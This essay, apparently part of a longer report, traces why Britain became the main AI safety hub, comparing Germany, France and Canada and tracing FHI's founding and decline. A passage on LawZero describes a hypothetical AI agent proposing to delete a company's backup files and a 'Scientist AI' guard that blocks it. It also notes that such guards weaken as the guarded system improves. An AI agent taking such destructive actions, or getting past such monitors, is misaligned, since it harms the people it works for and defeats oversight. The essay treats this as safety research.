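France set up its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security shortly before the summit. According to Wählisch, it brings together four existing bodies with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, and it is not a separate legal entity. This is cheaper than the British approach and draws on experienced staff, but it leaves Paris without a single employer that a researcher from California could join, as Davies joined AISI.

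The two French organisations on the 2025 list, SaferAI and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), both started after ChatGPT came out and together have 19 posts. SaferAI grades AI companies on their risk management, and CeSIA teaches students and advises policymakers. SaferAI is already larger than CSER, which was 13 years old when the list appeared.

Germany's zero on that list is too low, because the list omits KIRA, a small Berlin non-profit that works on AI risks. KIRA had been pressing for a German AI security institute since at least March 2025, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Another submission in the register holds Britain up as the example and credits AISI with helping to make the country the third power in AI policy, after the United States and China. Tübingen, in the south-west, has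 at least two research groups working on language model safety, led by Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko.

German and French researchers are more visible in international work than their numbers suggest. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) wrote an update to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review that began with an interim report in 2024. Of the 13 lead writers and writing group members, three worked at German institutions, two at French ones and only one at a British university, though two called themselves independent. One team is a small sample, and the British government runs the project's secretariat. But Germany and France clearly have people who can do this work, even if they have few organisations to employ them.

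*Safe AI Germany (SAIGE)* describes an attempt to fix that. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who had worked on tests for AI models, started the organisation in January 2026 and was paying for it herself when she introduced it. It matches newcomers with mentors online, and accepted 22 of 69 applicants to its first programme. She argues that 35% of Germany's master's students study science and engineering, against an EU average of 25%, and that nearly all of these graduates go into ordinary industry because they see no other route. Her explanation fits the car projects well. Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* says she also hopes to run a residential fellowship in Berlin. It claims that Germany had no dedicated home for AI safety before 2026, but this overlooks KIRA and, earlier, the group that left for London. SAIGE's 22 part-time students are closer to what Giving What We Can had in 2009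 than to FHI, which had a salaried director and researchers in its first year.

### Which of the five causes were missing?

Germany and France also had philosophers who wrote about catastrophe. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979, five years before Parfit's book. He argued that technology had become powerful enough to end human life, that our first duty is to ensure that humanity survives, and that we should therefore give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. The book was widely read in Germany, especially by environmentalists. In France, Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in 2002 that people fail to prevent disasters because they don't really believe in them, and that they should think of a future catastrophe as certain in order to act in time.

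Either could have inspired an institute on existential risk, but they asked different things of their readers than Parfit's followers did. Jonas's principle is a limit on what we may risk, and a reader who accepts it will oppose dangerous technologies, as many German Greens did. It isn't a method for working out which danger is largest or where one more researcher would do the most good. Effective altruists had such a method, and within a few years it led graduates from work on malaria to work on AI. In 2022 Britain was also among the countries where effective altruists most favoured long-term causes over present ones, according to *EA Survey 2022 Geography*.

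| British cause | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Moral philosophy | Present in Jonas, but without a method for comparing causes; the Berlin group brought one and left | Present in Dupuy, but with no comparable movement behind it |
| English and ties to Berkeley | Easy enough in Berlin's offices and laboratories, harder in ministries; the best ties left with the Berlin group | English in the laboratories, French in government |
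| A laboratory like DeepMind | Missing; industry's safety research was about cars and machines | Large laboratories, but none whose leaders built a team for catastrophic risk |
| Donors | Some, with their money going mostly abroad | No large gift for this work before 2023 |
| A receptive government | From 2026 | Very interested in AI, much less in catastrophe |

France had a famous laboratory and an ambitious state, and Germany had effective altruists and generous donors, but neither combination was enough to create a comparable hub. Language was a modest handicap, mostly in policy work.

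The donor row is the hardest to interpret, because no one at a German or French university is known to have asked for such a gift. A rich German who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and wanted to support AI safety research could have given immediately to an institute in Oxford with a nine-year record, or to another in Cambridge.

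## Why did Canada, with its leading AI scientists, not form the hub?

Canada should have had a better chance than Germany or France. Researchers there can work in English and use it for most dealings with the federal government, and Toronto is a short flight from Boston and New York. Two of the three founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, worked in Canada for decades: Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The government began spending heavily on AI in 2017, earlier than most. Yet Canada's ten posts on the 2025 list are all at one organisation, which Bengio started that year.

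### What the 2017 strategy paid for

In March 2017 the federal government announced C$125m over five years for AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research funder, ran the programme with three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The four goals in CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* were more AI scientists and graduates, strong links between the three cities, a national research community, and a leading voice for Canada on the economic, ethical, policy and legal effects of AI.

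In return for the money, the institutes had to hire, publish, train students and help create Canadian jobs and companies. Alan Bernstein, then CIFAR's president, told the magazine University Affairs that the money would pay for 40 to 50 senior posts. He hoped the three institutes would train up to 300 postgraduates a year. Quebec had set aside another C$100m and Ontario C$50m, and a federal research fund had given three Montreal institutions C$93.6m for deep learning. Including the institutes' original funding, the total was about C$369m, or more than £200m. FHI's record grant, a year later, was for at most £13.4m.

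The strategy spread this money across Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. That was sensible, because Canada's best AI groups were already in those cities, but it made people who shared an unusual interest less likely to meet regularly. Toronto is about 500 km from Montreal and 2,700 km from Edmonton, while Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour from London by train.

Only the goal about AI's effects on society left room for work on catastrophic risk. CIFAR pursued it by funding working groups, which bring together people who already have jobs. The long-term posts went to chairs. Candidates had to be nominated by an institute, their work had to match its priorities, and they had to be leaders in AI research or young researchers likely to become leaders. Bostrom was 32 when he founded FHI and had no record in machine learning, so he would not have qualified.

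The people advising on Canada's AI strategy had heard of the risk that AI could cause human extinction. By September 2018 its eight international advisers included LeCun and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher in London who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But nobody had asked Canada's AI institutes to study that risk, and ministers had plenty of other reasons to fund AI.

Canadians did discuss AI safety, but mostly in the broad sense. In November 2017 a forum in Montreal released a declaration on responsible AI, built around seven values: wellness, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and accountability. Bengio, who was involved, was then most worried about jobs. He told University Affairs that AI would probably cause major social disruption, and that Canada needed to create some of the new wealth itself to pay for better social security and training.

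### When Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton had accepted much of the argument about dangerous machines long before he acted on it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation he had with Bostrom that year, after a conference at the Royal Society in London. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter then asked whether people could control such a machine, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

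Eight years later, Hinton no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He left Google at the start of May 2023, partly because of his age, and said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), "I have suddenly switched my views". The change was probably less sudden than he made it sound, since Lazarus (2023) reports in *The godfather of AI* that he had been unable to sleep for months.

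Hinton's reason was that two identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different material and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of their connections. People have to put their knowledge into words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading aloud the connection strengths of a small model, with a billion connections stored in 16 bits each, would take 13 years without a break. A fast link between computers can copy them in under a second. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He concluded that digital intelligence might be a better kind than ours, and that it could overtake us much sooner than he had assumed.

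Bengio describes his own change in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read Stuart Russell's book on controlling advanced AI before it came out in 2019, and understood the argument "intellectually". But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that nobody could design safety measures for machines so unlike the existing ones. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

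After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except its size and training. He had also spent more than two years on a method that he hoped would give AI the reasoning ability it lacked, so he had his own reason to think the gap might close. His concern grew through the winter and spring of 2023. By that August he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive within 5 to 20 years.

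Both men had already signed an open letter in 2015 calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, and he accepted an American grant for safety research in 2017. But scientists rarely build a research group around a danger they think is a century away, and students tend to work on what their supervisors find urgent.

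Expecting human-level AI soon was not enough to make a scientist prioritise safety. Richard Sutton in Edmonton, the third of Canada's great AI pioneers, told The New Yorker in 2015 that there was a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He has since argued that humanity should prepare for machines to succeed it rather than resist, so a student in Alberta who wanted to prevent that outcome would have had to look elsewhere for encouragement.

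The views of these scientists can't fully explain why Canada had no hub, because Britain's leading machine learning professors did not start the British one. A philosopher did, and the founders of the Cambridge centre, Tallinn, Price and Rees, were not AI researchers. The views of leading scientists probably mattered more for technical research. Bengio changed his mind in 2023 and had his own organisation two years later. If he had been as worried as Russell was in 2013, Montreal might have had a centre like Russell's by 2016, funded by the same donors.

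### An unfashionable subject with a patient funder

FHI's early years show how much an unpopular subject can gain from a sponsor who doesn't ask for quick results. Canada had such a sponsor in CIFAR, which it used for neural networks. CIFAR set up a group on AI and robotics in 1983 and kept supporting the field when most computer scientists considered it marginal. Bengio told University Affairs that following the fashion of the day would have been easier. In a comment under the article, Bernstein named long public support for uncertain research as a main reason for Canada's success.

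Nobody is known to have asked CIFAR or a Canadian philanthropist to support research on existential risk in the same way. CIFAR might well have refused, because when it took a risk on neural networks it was backing scientists with experiments to run, while Bostrom in 2005 had a philosophical argument and a list of dangers. Still, Oxford accepted a similar proposal because a colleague told Bostrom about Martin's gift at the right moment.

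Canada's lack of an institute mattered because people interested in AI safety had nowhere to work while they decided what to study. FHI gave young researchers two years to do this, and some of them later ran programmes at GovAI, DeepMind and AISI. In Montreal, a student worried about AI in 2015 could take a doctorate in machine learning and find a professor willing to discuss the subject, but afterwards no Canadian employer wanted a specialist in AI safety.

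Canada had plenty of sympathisers. It had more respondents per capita to the 2024 survey of effective altruists than Germany, and a little over half as many as Britain. Canadian sympathisers had a movement and a common language, but no local equivalent of the Oxford offices where their counterparts met every day.

### Where the graduates went

Until about 2015, AI researchers trained in Canada often left to work abroad. Cameron Schuler, who ran Amii, told University Affairs that the institute had trained students for 15 years "but we haven't had places for them to go in Canada". Salaries in southern California were one attraction. Doina Precup, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, said that three years earlier she would not have told a new PhD who wanted a research job to apply in Canada. By the end of 2017 she was telling students they could stay. Google, Facebook and Microsoft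 had opened or expanded laboratories in Canada, and she was running DeepMind's new Montreal office.

The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers supports her, since more respondents lived in Canada than had taken a first degree there. The numbers are small, but they don't suggest a general exodus. The strategy seems to have done what the government wanted, at least for ordinary AI research.

For people interested in catastrophic risk, the evidence consists of a few careers. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's student in Toronto, co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist, as AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* notes. In 2023 he and Leike led its team on controlling superintelligent AI. Krakovna earned her first degrees at the University of Toronto, then studied at Harvard and joined DeepMind's safety team in London. Krueger went from Bengio's laboratory to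 Cambridge. These cases may be unrepresentative, because nobody has published a count of Canadian graduates who entered the field, and famous people are easier to trace than those who stayed in Toronto and did something else.

Canada's closeness to the United States probably made its losses worse. A Canadian professional with an American job offer can often get permission to work under the North American trade agreement without entering the lottery that other foreigners face. The American visa system gave British and Czech researchers a reason to consider London, while Canadians could more easily move to Berkeley. But emigration was more a symptom than a cause of Canada's failure to become the hub, since people left for jobs that did not exist at home. If an institute like FHI had opened in Toronto in 2005, some Canadians would still have left for the United States, but some Americans might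 have moved to Canada.

### The institute that considered Toronto

In 2020 MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, was thinking of leaving Berkeley. The pandemic had scattered its staff, and people at MIRI were worried about American politics, the quality of government and the cost of living. In the autumn an employee wrote that MIRI was very seriously considering moving to another country, most likely Canada. By November the main options were the Toronto area and rural New Hampshire, according to *Location Discussion Takeaways*.

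That post came from a MIRI employee who was giving her own opinion and wanted the institute to stay. She estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area, connected by friendships, shared houses and jobs at several organisations. If MIRI left, most of them would have to choose between their friends and one employer. She and her housemates could think of only five people they knew who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire. Toronto had plenty of jobs and an international airport, but she thought the need for visas would keep many Americans from moving there.

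Her second choice, if the community had to leave the United States, was Oxford. Rationalists already knew the city, FHI and Bostrom were there, and London was an hour away by train. She admitted knowing little about the practical side of living in England, including how hard it was to get a work permit. The visa problem would have been the same in both countries, so her preference for Oxford shows how much she valued having colleagues already there.

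By May 2021 Canada had almost dropped out of the discussion. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* describes how hundreds of hours of searching had narrowed a long list to 30 places, all in the United States. The two favourites were near Bellingham, Washington, close to the Canadian border, and Peekskill, a small town north of New York City. MIRI wanted a secluded campus, preferably 50 acres or more, where researchers could take quiet walks and still reach a city. Readers could suggest a site in Canada if they thought the country less likely to turn against technology. The post does not explain what had happened to the Toronto plan.

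In June the institute decided not to move. The board member who had coordinated the search explained that MIRI had become less sure of its research strategy after a review in December 2020. It didn't want to take on a large upfront burden based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. The two favoured locations had also lost some of their appeal. Bellingham seemed isolated and dark in winter, and the Peekskill area had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

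Toronto was therefore further from getting MIRI than the early talk suggests, and it might not have gained much from the move anyway. The Open Philanthropy employee who commented on the May post, speaking personally, thought the rural sites would make it hard to hire good people, especially those whose partners also needed work. A campus in the Ontario countryside would have had the same drawback. To start a hub in Toronto, MIRI would have needed to bring other organisations along or attract new ones, and the secluded site it wanted was poorly suited to that.

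### Starting after 2023

Hinton and Bengio quickly became the best-known advocates of caution. They are the first two signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement that AI could cause human extinction, which Sunak asked the heads of the AI companies about in 2023. Canada then did several things that a country might do to build a hub, but the two scientists could easily advocate caution through institutions elsewhere. A non-profit in San Francisco published the statement, and the British government gave Bengio his most prominent job on the subject, as chair of the international report on AI safety.

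The Canadian government opened its own AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50m over five years. That is about £5.5m a year, a twelfth of what the British institute spends. Much of the work goes through CIFAR, which gives grants to university researchers, and the National Research Council, a federal research body. This is a cheap way to give Canada's existing AI professors a reason to take up safety, but it does not create a large employer in one place, as the British government did in London. The money is also small compared with Ottawa's ordinary spending on AI. The Canadian government's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* shows that the 2021 budget gave CIFAR C$208m over ten years and set aside C$40m for computing, two years before either scientist changed his mind.

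Canadian politicians were also slow to legislate. The government introduced a bill on high-risk AI systems in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. The minister for AI who took office that May promised to put more weight on economic benefits and less on regulation.

Bengio's new organisation, LawZero, is the stronger test of what a famous advocate can do. He launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30m, more than FHI's record grant. The donors included Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, all three of which had given to the British centres. LawZero has ten posts, more than FHI had in its early years, so Montreal has started well by FHI's standard.

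LawZero's research follows from Bengio's fear of machines that pursue goals. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no aims of its own. It could also act as a guard on other systems. For example, if a company's AI agent proposed deleting backup files to save money, the guard would estimate the probability of serious harm. The company's software would block the deletion if the estimate were above a limit that people had set, such as one in a thousand.

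The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again. Bengio noted in his 2023 essay that people could, with little effort, turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. A guard also has to understand the plans of the system it guards, which becomes harder as that system improves. Even so, a guard that catches most dangerous actions would be useful, and companies that sell agents have less reason to develop a system that does not act.

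Hinton has not founded anything comparable. He was 75 when he left Google, and Brown reports that he told his audience he had no simple solution to push. He has drawn enormous attention to the risk, and some Toronto researchers work on it, including David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor who led a safety team at Anthropic for a time. But to become a hub, a city needs someone to hire people and rent rooms, and fame can hinder that work by bringing many interview requests.

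Canada started late and has one well-funded organisation, LawZero, and a modest public grant programme. LawZero's ten posts are 4% of the technical posts at organisations that started in 2023 or later, while Britain has 35%. However, LawZero is in its first year, and the list leaves out university researchers at Mila and in Toronto. Canada also faces more competition than Britain did. In 2005 a young researcher interested in existential risk had hardly anywhere to go except Oxford. A Canadian with the same interest today can choose between Montreal and the many employers in London and the Bay Area, all of whom recruit in English.

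Montreal's best prospects may lie with people who already know both Montreal and Britain. Krueger trained in Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, built a safety group in Cambridge and has now returned with experience he could not have gained in Montreal ten years earlier.

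## How far did the outcome depend on a few people?

Bostrom's wife and young son lived in Montreal, and Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that he spent six months of each year with them. But FHI's staff and money were in Oxford, so he commuted across the Atlantic for years and never moved the institute.

Chance personal events turn up throughout the history of the British hub. For example, a colleague passed on a tip about a donor, and a philosopher shared a taxi with a millionaire. Whether such events decided the outcome depends on how long the effects of an early accident can last.

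### How an accident can fix a location

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the best-known theory of such accidents. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once clearly more drivers use one side, the other becomes dangerous, and soon everybody drives on the same side. That side may not be the better one, but a small payment would not persuade anyone to switch. Nobody could have predicted the result, because a dog running into the road might have changed it.

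Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, which gain from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. Researchers similarly gain from living near other researchers.

Arthur defined "small events" as events outside the knowledge of the person explaining the outcome, so they need not be random. The tip that Bostrom received had causes, but nobody would find it by studying Britain's philosophy, language or wealth.

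Suppose Oxford and Toronto each have one researcher on AI risk. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and the chance that a newcomer picks a city equals that city's share of existing researchers. The first newcomer is equally likely to pick either. If she goes to Oxford, it has two of the three researchers, so the second newcomer goes there with probability 2/3. If he does, the probability for the third is 3/4.

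Newcomers divide among cities in the same proportions as the people already there, so a city's expected final share equals its current share. The table shows how much one newcomer can change that expected share.

| Researchers already there (Oxford–Toronto) | Oxford's expected share if the newcomer picks Oxford | If the newcomer picks Toronto | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
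| 8–2 | 82% | 73% | 9 points |
| 80–20 | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

*Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, a mathematical paper on this kind of process, notes that every final split is equally likely. With 100 researchers, a split of 99 to 1 is as likely as one of 50 to 50, and one city has at least 80 of them in about 40% of cases. If newcomers chose by coin toss instead, such a lopsided split would almost never happen. But luck matters mostly at the start. Once Oxford leads by eight to two, Toronto has only about a 2% chance of ending up ahead in the long run.

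A city's chance of attracting newcomers may rise more than in proportion to the number of people already there. If the odds depend on the square of each city's numbers, a city that leads by eight to two has a 94% chance of getting the next newcomer, and eventually one city gets every newcomer.

In this model, a city that starts with no AI safety researchers never gains any. Real cities sometimes do, because someone starts the work where nobody was doing it, as Bostrom did in Oxford. The model can explain why others followed him there, but not why he started.

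Arthur's own model adds personal preferences. To apply it to cities, suppose that philosophers value Oxford at 10 points and Berkeley at 6, that engineers value them the other way round, and that each researcher already in a city adds a point. Philosophers go to Oxford unless Berkeley is more than four researchers ahead, and engineers go to Berkeley unless Oxford is that far ahead. People arrive in random order, so at some point one city will get five researchers ahead by chance, and from then on everyone will choose that city.

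AI safety has two main centres, so something must limit this effect. Arthur's *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (1989) showed that an industry ends up in one place if the benefit of having more neighbours has no upper limit, but may either concentrate or stay divided if there is one. In the example, if colleagues could never add more than three points, a philosopher would value Berkeley at 9 at most, so Oxford would always keep its philosophers. A limit is plausible for research because nobody can work closely with 300 people. American visa rules also keep some researchers away from Berkeley, however much they would like to join the researchers there.

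The British figures only loosely fit the simple model of proportional growth. Under that model a country's share should stay roughly constant, but Britain's share of technical posts is about twice as large at organisations that started in 2023 or later as at older ones, and its share of non-technical posts is much smaller. Newcomers often arrive in large groups, because one prime minister can add 50 posts in two years.

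### The tip and the dinner

Bostrom heard about James Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom already knew of Martin, and he took a proposal to the university's development office.

FHI's staff preferred a story in which a single dinner won Martin over. Oxford liked to seat donors next to its more interesting academics, and one night it is said to have seated Martin next to Bostrom, who explained existential risk to him. One early member of staff told Ough that Martin was "blown away". But Bostrom could no longer remember which dinner was which and insisted that there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so he can't be asked. Ough first presents the dinner as institute lore, then mentions it as a fact near the end of the chapter.

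The dinner made little difference, because Bostrom had other ways to reach Martin's money. It mattered more that he happened to hold a fellowship at the university to which Martin was about to give £70m. The postdoctoral fellowship was temporary, so without the gift he would have needed another job within a few years, perhaps in the United States, where he had already taught at Yale.

Martin's gift at first paid a few people for three years. Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", because he also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took an interest in its research. According to Ough, no other institute of its kind existed when FHI opened. The closest substitute was MIRI in California, which was already working on the dangers of AI but had no university backing. Without Martin's gift, someone who wanted a job in this field in 2006 would have had to look to MIRI.

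Bostrom would probably have pursued the same ideas anywhere. By 2003 he had described his best-known example, a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. He needed a university that would let him hire people to work on the subject, and most would have hesitated. If a donor in New Haven or Gothenburg had made the offer, he would have had good reasons to accept it. So an institute like FHI probably would not have opened in 2005 without Bostrom, and it would not have been in Oxford without Martin.

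### The taxi in Copenhagen

Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price shared a taxi in the summer of 2011. Tallinn told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price, who worked mainly on the philosophy of time, had not thought much about the subject. He moved from the University of Sydney to a chair at Cambridge that same year. If they had met a few years earlier, they might well have founded their centre in Australia, which was also English-speaking and had philosophers, but had no such institute.

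Martin Rees, the third founder alongside Tallinn and Price, was already in Cambridge. In 2003 he had published *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback. As a former president of the Royal Society, he could also protect an odd project from ridicule. But he had been worried for nine years without starting a centre, because he lacked Tallinn's money and Price's enthusiasm.

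They also needed someone to run it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in Oxford, took on the work in Cambridge as well and became CSER's founding executive director. Sandberg calls him "instrumental in making it real". A professor and an investor could not easily have found another capable administrator who knew the research, its donors and the objections that universities raised, because FHI was almost the only place to learn these things. The Cambridge centre therefore owed a good deal to FHI, even though the idea for it came from outside.

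The taxi ride also led to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, through CSER's grant application. Together the two centres have 28 posts on the 2025 list of organisations, though much of the Leverhulme Centre's work is not about catastrophe. Without the meeting, Tallinn would probably have given the money to somebody else. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Boston with a different group of academics, so his interest in the subject didn't depend on Price or on Cambridge.

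### Would Britain have had a hub anyway?

Perhaps some group of this kind would have formed in Britain whoever was involved. Oxford, Cambridge and London have some of the best universities in the world, and London has plenty of capital. Works in Progress' *Clusters Rule Everything Around Me* suggests that accidents can decide between places that are already in contention. Its example is that California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. This may have helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston in software, because engineers could take what they knew to the next company. On this view, Bostrom and Tallinn affected only where in Britain the researchers worked and how early they started.

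The job counts partly support the view that the outcome depended on a few people. Martin's gift and the taxi ride led fairly directly to GovAI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and two small Oxford groups where former FHI staff work, Forethought and Aligned AI. These five have 78 of Britain's 289 posts. Without them Britain would still have 211, mostly because of DeepMind and the government, and would remain far ahead of France and Germany. But this assumes that everyone else would have come to Britain anyway, which favours the view that those few people mattered less. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, for example, started on FHI's governance team.

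The effect is much larger among the organisations that started before 2023. Without GovAI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and Forethought, the number of non-technical posts at these older organisations in Britain would fall from 111 to 35. The same exercise reduces posts at the older technical organisations only from 57 to 55. Their size depended on other people, above all Hassabis, who insisted on staying in London.

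Edinburgh is a good test of what universities can do by themselves. It has been a leading centre of AI research since the 1960s, and it shares a language and a national government with London. None of the larger British organisations on the list has its head office there. Distance from London is part of the reason, but Edinburgh also never had an institute like FHI, or anybody like Bostrom or Price to start one.

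Research on other fields also suggests that individuals matter. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied American biotechnology companies started between 1976 and 1989. They found that the number of highly productive "star" scientists in an area was the main influence on where and when companies appeared, though excellent university departments mattered too. Detroit's car industry and Silicon Valley's chip industry grew largely through spin-offs, as people left a few leading firms and set up their own nearby.

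In 2005, however, Bostrom was 32, had a temporary post and worked on a subject that most academics ignored. He became famous with *Superintelligence*, which he wrote over about five years at FHI, where colleagues criticised the drafts. In biotechnology, the star scientists had usually made their discoveries before the companies arrived, whereas FHI was founded before Bostrom was a star and helped to make him one. A university looking for the most eminent person in the field would not have chosen him.

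Ough thinks the field of AI governance would still have emerged without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people. This is probably right, but it leaves open where the field would have emerged. If it had started only once ChatGPT made it urgent, London would have had no head start in competing for researchers.

### GovAI leaves the university

FHI's decline showed how firmly the field had settled in Britain. If people had come only for the institute, they would probably have moved away once it stopped hiring, whereas most would probably have stayed if they had come to be near colleagues.

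GovAI was the most important part of FHI to survive it. In 2016, before the team existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of competing AI projects, which showed that when the winner takes everything, each project has a reason to cut back on safety to finish first. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had taught at Yale, joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance and published a research agenda the next year. The programme also produced a report by Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities, which corrected several common misconceptions, and a proposal that AI companies should promise in advance to share any enormous profits.

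In 2021, a year into the philosophy faculty's hiring freeze, Dafoe's team, by then FHI's largest, left the university and became independent. It lost the Oxford name but was free to hire. By 2025 it had about 40 posts and a head office in London. Someone else could probably have led research on AI governance, since FHI had already begun it, but another leader would have been less likely to build a team big enough to survive outside the university.

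The rest of FHI stayed, though its staff had foreseen the danger. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them, and many suggested trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI was near its largest and had a big grant. By June 2022, after two years of the freeze, FHI had much less to move.

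### Where FHI's people went

Ough writes that dozens of former FHI staff now work at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government agencies. Neither he nor Sandberg counts them by country. The table covers 16 of the better-known people who worked at FHI or on its joint projects and whose later careers are public.

| Where they went | People |
|---|---|
| Oxford | Ord and Fin Moorhouse (Forethought), Armstrong (Aligned AI) |
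| London | Ben Garfinkel (GovAI), Dafoe and Farquhar (Google DeepMind), Leung (AISI) |
| Cambridge | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| United States | Leike (Anthropic), Owain Evans (Truthful AI), Beckstead (Open Philanthropy), Jason Matheny (RAND), Ding (George Washington University), Robert Long (Eleos AI) |
| Elsewhere | Sandberg (Stockholm), Kulveit (Prague) |

Half of the people in the table are in Britain. The sample is small and leaves out most of the junior researchers, who may have moved more or less often. It also omits some jobs, such as Leung's at OpenAI and Leike's at DeepMind. Several of the Americans, including Beckstead and Matheny, went home long before FHI was in trouble. Matheny later founded the policy centre in Washington that received $55m from Open Philanthropy, so FHI helped to build the American side of the field too.

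The organisations that FHI's people joined or started are clearer evidence than their careers. GovAI, Forethought and Aligned AI are all British and have about 50 posts between them, more than the 40 or so that FHI had at its peak. Abroad, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new institute in Stockholm where he could continue his old research, and some people in Berkeley proposed an "FHI of the West". Britain lost an unusual institute when FHI closed, but the field did not move to another country.

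Oxford lost its early lead. It had the earliest institute, the charities of the effective altruism movement and, for a few years, probably the largest group of researchers on existential risk in the world. It now has about 10 of Britain's 289 posts. Researchers can move from Oxford to London without needing a visa, learning a new language or losing old friends, so little kept them in Oxford once London had more jobs. Moving to California or Paris is harder, so the early accidents did much more to keep the field in the region than in Oxford itself.

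Losing a leading figure can also make room for others. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Afterwards the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published more, and an unusually large share of their papers were highly cited. Something similar happened in Britain, where groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities grew while FHI's philosophers lost their institute. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT did far more to attract the newcomers than FHI's troubles did.

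FHI's closure in April 2024 was an easy test because DeepMind, GovAI and AISI were all hiring within an hour or so of Oxford by then, so former staff could change jobs without moving. An earlier closure would have been much harder for the field to survive. Martin's first grant was for three years, and FHI then had a director and three researchers. If Martin's school had not renewed the funding in 2008, they could not have joined CSER, DeepMind or a government institute, because none of these existed yet.
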